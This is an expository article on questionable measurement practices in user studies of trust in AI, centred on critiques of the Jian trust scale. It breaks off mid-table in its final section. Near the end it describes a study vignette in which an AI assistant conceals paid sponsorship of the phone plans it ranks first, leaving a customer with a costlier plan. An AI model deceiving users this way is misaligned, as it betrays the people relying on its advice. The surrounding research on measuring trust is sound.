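# Questionable measurement in user studies of trust in AI and AI transparency

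## What these studies measure, and when a measurement is questionable

User studies of trust in AI are experiments and surveys in which people use an AI system, or watch one work, and then report how much they trust or understand it. Researchers run them to learn whether features such as explanations and warnings change how people treat a system's output. Many papers end with advice on how to design such features or how a person should supervise the system. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use one to measure it. Whether the advice is sound depends largely on whether those questionnaires measure what they are meant to measure.

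The following invented study introduces the vocabulary. Forty people play loan officers. Each reads twenty applications and decides which to approve, with an AI adviser recommending a decision on every one. Half the participants see only the recommendation, and the other half also see a one-sentence explanation, such as "The applicant's income has fallen for two years." Participants lose part of their pay if they approve bad loans. At the end they rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including "I can depend on the adviser", "The adviser is open about its reasons" and "I can see how the adviser reaches its recommendations". The researchers average the ten ratings into a trust score. The mean score is 5.2 with explanations and 4.6 without. The difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this large less than 5%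 of the time. The researchers conclude that explanations increase trust and that lenders should provide them.

In this research, trust is most commonly defined as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. The definition comes from *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that draws on work about trust between people and within organisations. The loan officers have money at stake because trust hardly matters for someone with nothing to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. A loan officer who approves an application because the adviser recommends it relies on the adviser, whatever the officer's attitude. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on, or find that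 doing so takes more effort than it saves.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the adviser. It depends on how often the adviser is right and on anything else about it that would justify trust. Participants can only form an impression of it, which may be wrong. A lender should want appropriate reliance, meaning that loan officers follow the adviser when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Lee and See open their review with examples of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefits. If the adviser in the loan study picks badly, a rise in trust from 4.6 to 5.2 is bad for the lender.

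Transparency is what a system discloses about how it works or why it gave an output. In the loan study, it is the added sentence. A person's rating of transparency is called perceived transparency. The two statements about being open and about seeing how the adviser reaches its recommendations measure this instead of trust. People who received explanations will naturally agree with them more. Suppose they rate each of the two three points higher than the other group does and rate the remaining eight the same. Their total rises by six points and their average by 0.6, which accounts for the whole reported effect without any change in trust.

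Psychologists call an unobservable quality such as trust a construct. Each statement is an item, and a set of items that researchers combine into one score is a scale. In these terms, the loan researchers defined one construct but included items about another in their scale.

### How researchers build and check a scale

*Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) divides scale development into eighteen steps and allows up to a year for planning alone. Developers start with a written definition of the construct that is clear enough to exclude related concepts. Defining trust as an expectation of help under risk, for example, would have excluded the two items about openness. Developers then write three or four times as many items as they mean to keep. They show the items to three to ten experts and interview five to fifteen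 people from the intended population to find out how they understand the wording.

A large sample then answers the remaining items, and the developers study the correlations between the answers, usually with factor analysis. This method assumes that items correlate because a smaller number of unseen variables, called factors, influence the answers. If people who say they can depend on the adviser also tend to call it accurate, while their answers about openness vary separately, the analysis will indicate two factors. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Stefana and colleagues regard loadings below 0.30 as insufficient, because the item and the factor then share less than a tenth of their variance (0.30 squared is 0.09). To decide how many factors to keep, developers can compare each one with the factors that random numbers would yield, a procedure called parallel analysis.

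All this is exploratory and produces only a hypothesis about the scale's structure. Developers test that hypothesis with confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify in advance which items belong to which factor and check how closely that model reproduces the correlations, preferably in a fresh sample.

Score reliability is the consistency of a scale's scores. It differs from the reliability of an AI system, which engineers use to mean that the system seldom fails. Researchers can estimate score reliability by giving the scale to the same people twice and comparing the results. More often, they compute Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that normally falls between 0 and 1 and requires giving the scale only once.

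Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct, and no single number expresses it. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, treat it as the main criterion for any measurement and find that methods for measuring trust often fall short. The evidence includes correlations with other measures of the same or a closely related construct (convergent evidence) and clearly weaker correlations with measures of different constructs (discriminant evidence). Walker and colleagues name acceptance, perceived safety and comfort as the constructs that researchers most need to distinguish from trust.

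Criterion evidence links the score to something outside the scale that it should track. Scharowski and colleagues ran such a test with 1,485 US residents, who each watched two short videos. The videos showed an automated car that either drove safely or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and a chatbot that either answered simple questions correctly or said the sky was brown. A trust scale would have failed the test if both chatbots had scored the same on it.

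### Why a high alpha is not enough

Papers that give any evidence about a scale often stop at Cronbach's alpha, with 0.70 as the customary minimum. When the items have similar variances, alpha depends on just two quantities, the number of items *k* and the average correlation *r* between pairs of items:

α = *k·r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.30 give an alpha of 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. Twenty such items give 0.90, so a researcher can raise alpha simply by adding similar items.

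The formula for alpha does not depend on what the items are about. A questionnaire could have ten items, five on trust and five on how much people like the colours of the screen. If items within each set correlate at 0.60 and items from different sets do not correlate at all, then 20 of the 45 possible pairs correlate at 0.60 and 25 at zero. The average correlation is 0.27, and alpha is 0.78. A reader who saw only that alpha would think the ten items formed a respectable scale of one thing, when they measure two unrelated things. Stefana and colleagues warn that high correlations between items do not ensure a single underlying construct. Very high correlations may only mean that the items repeat each other.

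Alpha can even be high when the items mean nothing. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) discusses three experiments in which Maul gave people deliberately meaningless items. In the first, Maul replaced the key word in a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence with the meaningless word "gavagai". Alpha was 0.91. It was 0.96 in the second, which used statements in dummy Latin, and 0.96 in the third, where each item consisted of a number and a blank.

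Arias and colleagues repeated the gavagai experiment with 610 people, obtained an alpha of 0.92, and then asked them whether they had given the word a meaning. Four in five said they had. Some took it to mean intelligence and others personality, and they applied that meaning to all eight items. Among the 114 people who had given it no meaning, alpha fell to 0.55. These self-chosen meanings partly explain the high overall alpha, because they gave most respondents a question to answer.

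That explanation does not apply to the team's other experiment, in which 548 people rated how well seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89. A single-factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, and much better than it fitted answers about seven real adjectives for extraversion. Further analysis suggested that there were three groups of respondents. One group chose answers near the middle of the scale, another rejected nearly every adjective, and the rest answered more or less at random. Mixing such groups in one sample makes the items correlate, which raises alpha.

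Arias and colleagues still defend factor analysis, and blame researchers who treat a good fit as proof. Such researchers need a theory of what people do when they answer, tested against rival explanations. In the loan study, an obvious rival explanation is that participants formed one general impression, perhaps that the program was pleasant to use, and marked all ten items accordingly, which would also produce an excellent alpha.

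### How psychology came to examine its own methods

Psychologists began their reform with statistics and turned to measurement later. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reported an experiment in which 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = .040). The participants were real and each statistical test was legitimate. The absurd result came from choices that researchers routinely make after seeing their data and don't report in their papers.

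Simmons and colleagues then simulated such choices on 15,000 random samples in which no real effect existed. Without these choices, a test at the usual threshold should give a significant result in 5% of samples. A researcher who records two related outcomes, and tests each of them as well as their average, finds something significant in 9.5% of samples. If the researcher can also add participants when the first test fails, include gender in the analysis when that helps, and choose to drop one of three conditions, the rate rises to 60.7%.

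As a remedy, they asked authors to report every measure, condition and exclusion, along with the rule for ending data collection. They also asked for at least 20 participants per group. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later called their own minimum "comically low", too small to detect in a representative sample that men weigh more than women. They now advise readers to presume that a study with fewer than 50 per group is too small unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a design that measures each person many times. The loan study has 20 per group. By 2018 they also advocated preregistration, in which researchers record their measures and analyses before collecting data.

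*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) describes a large collaborative project that repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, compared with 36% of the repetitions. The effects in the repetitions were on average half as large. A failed repetition does not prove the original wrong, because it can fail by chance, but chance could hardly explain a drop of that size.

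Bigger samples and preregistration protect against chance results, but they don't fix a scale that measures the wrong construct. If the loan researchers preregistered their study and repeated it with 2,000 participants, the two items on openness would produce the same 0.6 points, and the finding would count as a successful replication.

### Questionable measurement practices

*Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) introduced the term "questionable measurement practices" for "decisions researchers make that raise doubts about the validity of the measures" in a study, and so about its conclusion. The term applies whatever the researcher's motive, whereas fraud requires an intent to deceive. A questionable practice may be deliberate misrepresentation, but it may also come from ignorance or haste, or simply from a methods section that omits the wording of the items.

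The older term "questionable research practices" covers practices such as dropping participants or trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. Discussion of these has focused on distorted statistics. Flake and Fried consider "questionable measurement practices" a broader category, because a poor or poorly described measure can damage all four kinds of validity that methodologists distinguish. The loan study could fail on each of them.

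| Kind of validity | What is in doubt | How measurement could damage it in the loan study |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Whether the explanations caused the difference | Explanations change how people understand the items, so the two groups in effect answer different questions |
| External | Whether the result holds for other people and settings | The researchers tried the items only on students, and professional loan officers read them differently |
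| Statistical-conclusion | Whether the statistical inference is correct | The researchers scored the scale in several ways and reported one |
| Construct | Whether the score represents trust | Two of the ten items concern openness |

Flake and Fried calculate that a ten-item questionnaire can be scored in 1,023 ways. Each item is either included in the sum or left out, which gives 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, combinations, including one with no items. Hardly anyone would try them all, but a researcher who is willing to drop up to two items that "did not work" still has 56 scores to choose from (one with all ten items, ten with nine, and 45 with eight) and could find a respectable reason for any of them. Because the scores overlap heavily, testing all 56 is less risky than running 56 independent tests, but every extra test still adds another opportunity for a chance finding. Flake and Fried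 also give a real example, the competitive reaction time task, a laboratory measure of aggression that researchers had scored in more than 150 ways across 130 publications.

Two scales can also share a name but measure different things, a problem psychologists call the jingle fallacy. In one meta-analysis that Flake and Fried cite, the correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranged from −.44 to −.19 depending on the scales used. Scharowski and colleagues describe the same confusion in AI research, where some questionnaires that researchers use for trust measure trustworthiness instead, through items on a system's capability or benevolence.

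Flake and Fried propose six questions that authors should answer about their measures, and they cite surveys showing that authors rarely supply this information. Across seven journals in health education and behaviour, between 40% and 93% of measures lacked evidence of validity. A review of emotion research examined 356 uses of a measure and found that 69% included no reference to earlier research or a systematic development process. In a sample of 433 scales from the 2014 volume of a leading social psychology journal, authors gave no source for 40% and did not state the number of items for 19%.

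These counts cover only what authors reported, and a scale can be sound even if the paper gives no evidence that it is. Still, missing evidence appears to be a bad sign. Flake and Fried cite tests on new data in which measures with less published evidence were also less likely to perform well.

Recent counts are similar. *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* (Goos, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examines 77 measures in the Many Labs projects, in which laboratories around the world jointly repeated well-known psychological studies. It compares the original articles with the protocols for the repetitions.

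| Share of multiple-item measures with | Original studies | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| A reported coefficient of score reliability | 34.2% | 11.4% |
| Any reported evidence of validity | 21.1% | 14.3% |

An earlier survey of a different set of replicated studies found higher shares for score reliability (60.8% and 37.1%) and lower shares for validity (9.3% and 6.2%). The samples differ too much to establish a trend. Nearly half of the 77 measures consisted of a single item, for which alpha cannot be calculated. The replicating teams also changed 54.5% of the measures, in one case cutting a 48-item conscientiousness scale to two items.

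Because the Many Labs data are public, Goos and colleagues could compute alpha themselves. Alpha averaged 0.66 across the 19 measures with usable data, which is below the customary minimum. For 14 of these measures, it varied between laboratories more than chance would explain. Alpha describes the answers of one sample, so a good value in an earlier paper does not carry over to new participants. Authors may also report it selectively. Goos and colleagues cite Hussey and others, who found a suspicious cluster of published alphas at 0.70 and few just below.

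The pattern extends beyond laboratory psychology. *Unpacking mathematical gender stereotypes*, a review of 25 years of research on beliefs about gender and mathematics, identified 42 psychometric instruments. The studies reported no evidence of score reliability for 19 of them (45.2%) and mostly reported alpha for the others.

These surveys do not give a comparably detailed count for trust in AI, but Scharowski and colleagues describe the same practices in that field. Most studies of human trust in AI do not report the psychometric quality of their questionnaires, and many use a single item or a set of items written for that study. Others borrow a scale from an older field, such as factory or cockpit automation. When Scharowski and colleagues began their work, they knew of no trust questionnaire validated for AI.

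## The most used trust questionnaire: the Jian scale

The Jian scale consists of twelve statements about "the system", such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automation in general. Scharowski and colleagues, who set out to validate it after AI researchers had adopted it, describe it as by far the most frequently used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. Researchers also call it the TPA, the TIAS or the Trust in Automated Systems Survey.

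Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered, so a fault in it would recur in many studies. Other researchers reword the scale, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily compromise a validated survey.

### From words to statements

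Jian, Bisantz and colleagues explain how they built the scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a technical report for the US Air Force with the same title as the later article. They objected that earlier researchers had written trust questionnaires from theory and assumed that distrust is the opposite of trust. Research on seating had recently found that comfort and discomfort involve different factors, and the team borrowed its method to see whether trust and distrust do too.

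In the first step of the scale's development, seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote down what trust and distrust meant to them. They also judged whether each of 138 words, taken from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, was positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The team dropped irrelevant and ambiguous words, added new ones from the students' descriptions, and arrived at a list of 96. But it kept words from older questionnaires, including "familiarity", even if the students thought them irrelevant.

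Next, 120 students rated how closely each of the 96 words related to trust or, in other groups, to distrust. Some groups thought about trust between people, some about trust in automated systems and some about trust in general. The team kept 30 of the words with the strongest positive or negative ratings.

Another 30 students then rated how similar these words were to one another. There are 435 possible pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky", and the task took one to two hours. Each student considered only one of the three kinds of trust, so the ratings for automated systems came from ten people.

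Jian and colleagues ran a cluster analysis on the similarity ratings. The procedure starts with each word on its own and repeatedly joins the most similar words or groups, which produces a tree. Cutting the tree at a chosen level of similarity separates it into branches, and each branch is a cluster. The team chose a level that gave roughly as many clusters as an earlier factor analysis had suggested. This produced twelve clusters, and they wrote one statement for each.

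| | Words in the cluster | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | betray, cheat, deception, falsity, lie, misleading, phony | The system is deceptive |
| 2 | sneaky, steal | The system behaves in an underhanded manner |
| 3 | distrust, mistrust, suspicion | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs |
| 4 | beware | I am wary of the system |
| 5 | cruel, harm | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome |
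| 6 | assurance, confidence | I am confident in the system |
| 7 | security | The system provides security |
| 8 | honor, integrity | The system has integrity |
| 9 | fidelity, loyalty | The system is dependable |
| 10 | friendship, honesty, love, promise, reliability, trustworthy | The system is reliable |
| 11 | entrust | I can trust the system |
| 12 | familiarity | I am familiar with the system |

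The first five statements concern distrust and the other seven concern trust. Some represent their clusters poorly. For example, "The system is reliable" stands for a cluster that includes honesty, friendship and love. Familiarity got its own statement because it resembled none of the other words, though people can be familiar with a system that they distrust. That statement has performed badly since. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale on 540 people who read about various AI applications. The familiarity statement's correlation with the rest of the scale ranged from .33 to .39, depending on the application, while every other statement's correlation was at least .46.

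Nobody in the three original studies used an automated system or rated one with the twelve statements. Jian and colleagues acknowledged this and called the scale "proposed". They described validating it by having people work with a system, making its performance worse, and checking that people's reliance and ratings both fall.

### An audit of the scale

George Mason University's database of scales for human–robot interaction rates published questionnaires against 13 criteria. The Jian scale meets six, or 46%. It gets credit because the team explained where the words came from, listed them all, described how it removed some, used a suitable statistical method, explained the number of factors, and printed the final statements.

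The failures are more serious for anyone who wants to use the scores. The 2000 paper does not define trust, so the reviewers could not confirm that the statements match a definition. Its study had fewer than ten participants per initial item, and the paper does not give factor loadings for all the items. It also does not test the final scale's structure or validity, or report a reliability coefficient for the scores. The reviewers add that the paper does not report how words became statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements.

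They also noticed that the published clusters seem to match the ratings for trust between people better than those for trust in machines. If so, the statements would be based on the wrong data. But the technical report probably just has the labels on two of its tree diagrams swapped. Its text and table group the words for automated systems in the same way, and only the tree diagrams differ.

The 46% rating covers only the original publication, so later research could still show that the scale works. Several researchers have tried to show this, and their results reopened a question that Jian and colleagues thought they had settled.

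### Whether trust and distrust are opposites

Jian and colleagues compared each word's average rating for trust with its average rating for distrust. For automated systems, the correlation across words was −.95. Squaring this gives 0.90, so they reasoned that anything other than a single dimension from distrust to trust could explain at most 10% of the variance in the ratings. On this view, a researcher needs only one score. Researchers usually calculate it by reversing the five distrust ratings (subtracting each from 8) and then averaging all twelve.

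But this correlation comes from ratings of words, not of the systems the scale is meant to rate. Suppose some people rate how closely "honey", "sugar", "lemon" and "vinegar" relate to sweetness, and others rate the same words for sourness. The two sets of averages will have a strong negative correlation, yet lemonade is both sweet and sour. Similarly, English speakers may agree that "loyalty" belongs with trust and "sneaky" with distrust, and still both trust and distrust a particular system. Averaging over many raters also removes individual differences, which tends to make correlations look stronger.

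Some theorists of trust between people hold that trust and distrust can coexist. In their account, trust involves hope and confidence, while distrust involves fear and suspicion and leads people to protect themselves. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who has seen a chatbot write excellent poems but fail to provide accurate scientific references. This person has good reason both to trust and to distrust the chatbot, and may happily use it for poetry while checking every reference.

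A single score doesn't show such a combination. A user with strong feelings both ways might answer 6 to all twelve statements, and a newcomer with hardly any opinion might answer 2 to all of them. After the five distrust items are reversed, the first user's average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12, or 4.3, and the newcomer's is (7 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 12, or 3.7. Both appear to have moderate trust.

*Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust* (Spain, Bustamante and Bliss, 2008) was the first paper to challenge the single dimension. Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and completed the Jian scale after each of three trials. According to *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), the 2008 study compared three models (one factor, two unrelated factors and two correlated factors), and the model with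 two correlated factors fitted best. Wright's team also found two factors when they re-analysed US Army data.

Sixty people is a small sample for such a comparison. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 20 observations for every quantity a model estimates. The model with two correlated factors estimates 25 (twelve loadings, twelve error variances and the correlation between the factors), so it would need 500 observations. Spain and colleagues had at most 180, three from each student.

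### The largest test

Scharowski and colleagues preregistered their video study and had far more data. Each of the 1,485 participants saw either a good car and a bad chatbot or the reverse. They completed the scale, with "the system" changed to "the AI", after each video, which gave 2,970 sets of answers.

Confirmatory factor analysis starts from the variances of the items and the covariances between them (a covariance is a correlation before standardisation). Twelve items have 78 of these. A single-factor model has 24 quantities to estimate, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom, or 54 ways the model could turn out wrong. The two-factor model has one more to estimate, which leaves 53. The chi-squared statistic, χ², measures the total mismatch between model and data. Because it grows with sample size, almost any model is rejected in a large study, so researchers rely on indices that adjust for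 this.

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the mismatch per degree of freedom, for a sample of *N* people:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − *df*) / (*df* · (*N* − 1))]

In *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, for example, Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022) fitted two factors to the answers of 508 Chinese adults and obtained a χ² of 122.97 with 53 degrees of freedom. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is therefore √(69.97 / 26,871), or .05. Lower values indicate a better fit.

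The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no items correlate. A CFI of .90 means that the model's mismatch with the data is 90% smaller than the baseline's. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model predicts. Scharowski and colleagues used the usual cutoffs for all three, and applied a correction because the answers were not normally distributed.

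| Index | Cutoff | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or below | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or above | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model misses every cutoff. The two-factor model fits much better, but its RMSEA of .103 is still far above the .06 cutoff, and its CFI passes by only .002. Scharowski and colleagues rely on the other two indices and the size of the improvement to conclude that researchers should use the scale with two factors. But the figures don't show that two is the right number, because two factors leave substantial correlations between answers unexplained. Cai and colleagues got a good fit with two factors (RMSEA .05, CFI .97), so the poor fit may depend on the sample or on what people are rating.

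Across all the videos, trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the original −.95, although the older figure comes from ratings of words. The −.70 also partly reflects differences between the videos, because almost everyone trusted the good systems more than the bad ones and distrusted them less, which alone produces a negative correlation. The published means and standard deviations imply that the correlation among people who watched the same video averaged only about −.46. A viewer's trust in the AI therefore predicts that viewer's distrust rather poorly.

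The videos changed trust and distrust by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. Average trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and average distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. Anyone comparing good and bad systems of this sort would reach the same conclusion with one score or both. The evidence that distrust is a separate construct would be stronger if an event changed one score but not the other.

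The comparison was also an easy test for the scale to pass, since the bad chatbot said the sky was brown. Viewers had nothing at stake themselves and rated the risk in the good chatbot's scenario at only 8 out of 100. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, so it is doubtful that this scenario involved much trust, if any.

### Wording and order as a rival explanation

The five distrust statements are also the five unfavourable ones. Some respondents misread or skip over unfavourable statements. Some tend to agree with whatever they read, so they rate both "The system is deceptive" and "The system is dependable" higher, which weakens the negative correlation between the two. Factor analysis can then find two factors even if people hold only one attitude.

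Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility among their limitations. Researchers have seen wording distort the factors of questionnaires about usability and the look of websites, and have argued against treating those factors as separate constructs. Scharowski and colleagues reply that trust is different because there are theoretical reasons to separate it from distrust. Those are good reasons to look for two constructs, but they do not show that this questionnaire measures them separately.

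They also use a mood questionnaire to argue that distrust is not simply the reverse of trust. If it were, its correlations with mood would be the same size as trust's, with opposite signs. Instead, trust correlated at .41 with positive feelings and −.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at −.17 with positive feelings and .46 with negative ones. But a habit of giving high ratings would produce the same pattern, because it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones, and both positive correlations here are larger in size than both negative ones.

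"The system has integrity" is also awkward for the two-construct reading. In Cai and colleagues' data, this item loaded .77 on the factor that includes "reliable" and only −.22 on the one that includes "deceptive". Yet it means nearly the opposite of "The system is deceptive", so the two items might be expected to load on the same factor with opposite signs. The item's tone predicts which factor it loads on better than its subject matter does. A defender of two constructs could answer that people judge integrity and deceit separately, as the theory claims.

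The order of the statements also makes the second factor harder to explain, because all five distrust statements come first in the original questionnaire. People answer neighbouring questions in similar ways, and some may not notice that the sixth statement reverses the direction. Unless a researcher shuffles the statements, we would expect the same second factor whether the cause is a separate attitude, unfavourable wording or position on the page.

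To separate them, a researcher could write statements that vary subject and wording independently. Theorists who favour two constructs describe trust as an expectation of good outcomes and distrust as an expectation of bad ones, which suggests a set like this:

| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation of help | The system will be useful to me | The system will be useless to me |
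| Expectation of harm | The system is safe for me to use | The system is dangerous for me to use |

With several statements in each cell, the answers should group by row if trust and distrust are separate attitudes, and by column if wording creates the second factor. Grouping by row means that people who call the system useful disagree that it is useless, while their answers about danger vary separately. To test for an order effect, half the participants, chosen at random, would see the items shuffled and the other half would see the unfavourable ones first. A weaker correlation between favourable and unfavourable statements in the unshuffled half would be evidence of that effect. None of the validation studies described here used such a design, so they show that the Jian scale usually yields two factors but not what the second one is.

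### Positive bias and disagreement with other scales

Gutzwiller and colleagues tested whether the scale itself influences people's answers, and found evidence that the original version is skewed toward positive ratings. Such a bias cancels out when comparing two groups that completed the same form, if it affects both equally. But it is a serious problem when a developer reports that users gave a product 5.2 out of 7 and calls this high trust.

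The usual scoring also makes low scores hard to reach. A user who finds a program useless but not malicious could fairly answer "not at all" to every item, including those that describe the system as deceptive or harmful. After reversal, the seven trust items contribute 1 each and the five distrust items 7 each. The average is 3.5, near the middle of the scale, because the user's denial that the program is harmful counts as trust.

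Even without reversal, the scores have no fixed meaning. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, people who watched a video of the good chatbot answered both the seven trust items and a different questionnaire about trust in the situation at hand. Their average was 4.57 on the trust items and 5.49 on the other questionnaire, though both run from 1 to 7.

Across all their videos, these two measures correlated at .85, but the contrast between good and bad systems inflated that figure. *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared the Jian scale with one based on Lee and See's theory, using data from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments, all with similar automated aids. The two scales were only weakly related. In one experiment, students who handled three tasks at once reported more trust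 on the Jian scale than students who handled two, while the theory-based scale showed no difference. A researcher could have reported either result as a finding about trust, which is the jingle fallacy again. Yamani and colleagues traced the mismatch largely to the Jian scale's distrust items, which did not predict any part of the other scale.

### Averaging all twelve items anyway

McGrath and colleagues judge the scale more favourably. In each of their first two studies, 270 Americans read a short description of a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans, or a third application (a medical app in one study, a flight-booking app in the other). In the description, the system either served the reader well or let them down. Participants then completed the Jian scale, and the researchers averaged all twelve items into one score.

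In every application, scores for the good and bad versions differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. The researchers conclude that the scale is valid for AI.

Yet their own exploratory analysis found two factors, one made up of four distrust items and the other of the seven trust items. The remaining item, "I am wary of the system", loaded on both. A confirmatory analysis in the second study grouped the wary item with the distrust items and gave a CFI of .96 and an RMSEA of .09, which again misses the cutoff of .06. McGrath and colleagues concede that the two factors may be an artefact of the reverse-scored items. Alternatively, both may belong to a broader construct of trust, in which case averaging them would be reasonable.

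Their main argument for the single score is its internal consistency, with an alpha of .94. As the examples of colours and meaningless items showed, alpha does not establish how many constructs a scale measures. Scharowski and colleagues' results with the Jian scale also show this. Their alphas of .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items, together with the correlation of −.70, imply an alpha of about .94 for all twelve items combined. A single factor fitted those data badly despite this high alpha.

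The evidence from other measures is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. McGrath and colleagues predicted that people who generally trust other people would score higher. In the first study this was true for none of the three applications, and in the second only for the phone-plan assistant. They interpret the failed prediction as a finding about trust in AI. Cai and colleagues found a correlation of .22 with trust in other people and count it as support for the scale. The test is weak if researchers count a correlation as evidence for the scale but don't count a missing correlation as evidence against it.

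The link with intentions also needs care because the trust and intention items may measure the same thing. Participants rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" immediately after the trust items, on another seven-point scale, and some trust items correlated with these intentions at up to .92. The correlations also don't show whether trust scores predict reliance, because participants only read descriptions and never had to act on a recommendation. McGrath and colleagues call for studies of actual behaviour.

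Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to average the distrust items and the trust items separately, without reversing any. They also advise researchers to check the scale's structure in their own data or, if the sample is too small, share the data so that others can combine them with data from other studies. Reporting two scores is safer even for someone who doubts that distrust is a separate construct, because readers can calculate the combined score as (7 × trust + 5 × (8 − distrust)) / 12 but can't recover the two scores from a published total.

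### What three positive items can detect

McGrath and colleagues also developed a short form, because twelve items are too many for tracking trust from minute to minute. It keeps only items 6, 10 and 11, on confidence, reliability and trust, and refers to the AI assistant instead of "the system". They chose these by comparing all twelve items on four statistics: the item's correlation with the total score, its correlation with intentions, and how alpha and the average correlation between items changed when the item was removed.

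These criteria favour positive items because seven of the twelve items are positive, so they make up most of the total score, and the example statements of intention are positive too. Selecting for high correlations also favours items that repeat each other. The short form's alpha is .97, which for three items implies an average correlation of about .92, so participants treated the three statements as nearly the same question.

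In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, participants read about the phone-plan assistant and then completed either the full scale or the short form, assigned at random. The short form distinguished good versions of the assistant from bad ones at least as well as the full scale.

| Average score | Bad assistant | Good assistant | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance study, full scale | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
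| Performance study, short form | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Integrity study, full scale | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| Integrity study, short form | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

The short form can therefore detect a large change in people's general confidence in a system, so it is useful for tracking how trust falls after an error and then recovers. Its scores are not interchangeable with the full scale's. A poorly performing assistant scored 0.8 points lower on the short form than on the full scale, as one would expect without the reversed distrust items, which raise the full scale's average.

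McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three items concerns integrity, but argue that the short form still detects breaches of integrity. Their description of a dishonest assistant weakens that argument because the assistant also gave a bad recommendation. It listed sponsored phone plans first without disclosing the sponsorship, and the customer ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary. Participants may have marked the assistant down for the bad recommendation rather than the dishonesty. A fairer test would describe an assistant that conceals its sponsors but still finds a good plan. Users might well call that assistant both reliable and deceptive, but the short form has no item for reporting the deception.

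The same gap affects studies of oversight. A person who checks the output of a system that is nearly always right should be confident in the system but still wary of it. If a warning makes that person more watchful without lowering their confidence, scores on the three items will not change. Researchers also cannot use these items to detect someone who gives every statement the same high rating, because agreeing with all three is consistent.

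Keeping a distrust item would have done little statistical harm. Across McGrath and colleagues' applications, "I am wary of the system" correlated with the rest of the scale at .71 to .86, almost as strongly as "The system is reliable", at .76 to .88.

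## One transparency experiment scored in two ways

Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same answers depending on whether they report one Jian score or two. Wright and colleagues scored an experiment from the US Army Research Laboratory both ways. With a single trust score, people seemed to trust an agent less when they had to teach it. With separate scores for trust and distrust, the agent's transparency no longer seemed to affect trust.

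Twenty people worked with a software agent to identify possible threats among the people they came across in a simulated environment. The agent learned from their input. Each participant completed one scenario of about 16 minutes in each of four conditions and filled in the Jian scale after each one. In the opaque condition, the agent classified people without giving its reasons. In the reasons condition, it gave its reasons but did not show how it used the participant's input. In the feedback condition, it also used that input to fill gaps in its reasons, so participants could see what it had inferred. In the teaching condition, participants had to fill the gaps themselves before deciding whether someone was a threat.

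| Condition | Trust, 7 items (SD) | Distrust, 5 items (SD) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 4.67 (1.18) | 2.42 (1.12) | 5.05 |
| Reasons | 4.97 (1.01) | 2.23 (1.19) | 5.30 |
| Feedback | 5.16 (1.02) | 2.14 (1.11) | 5.45 |
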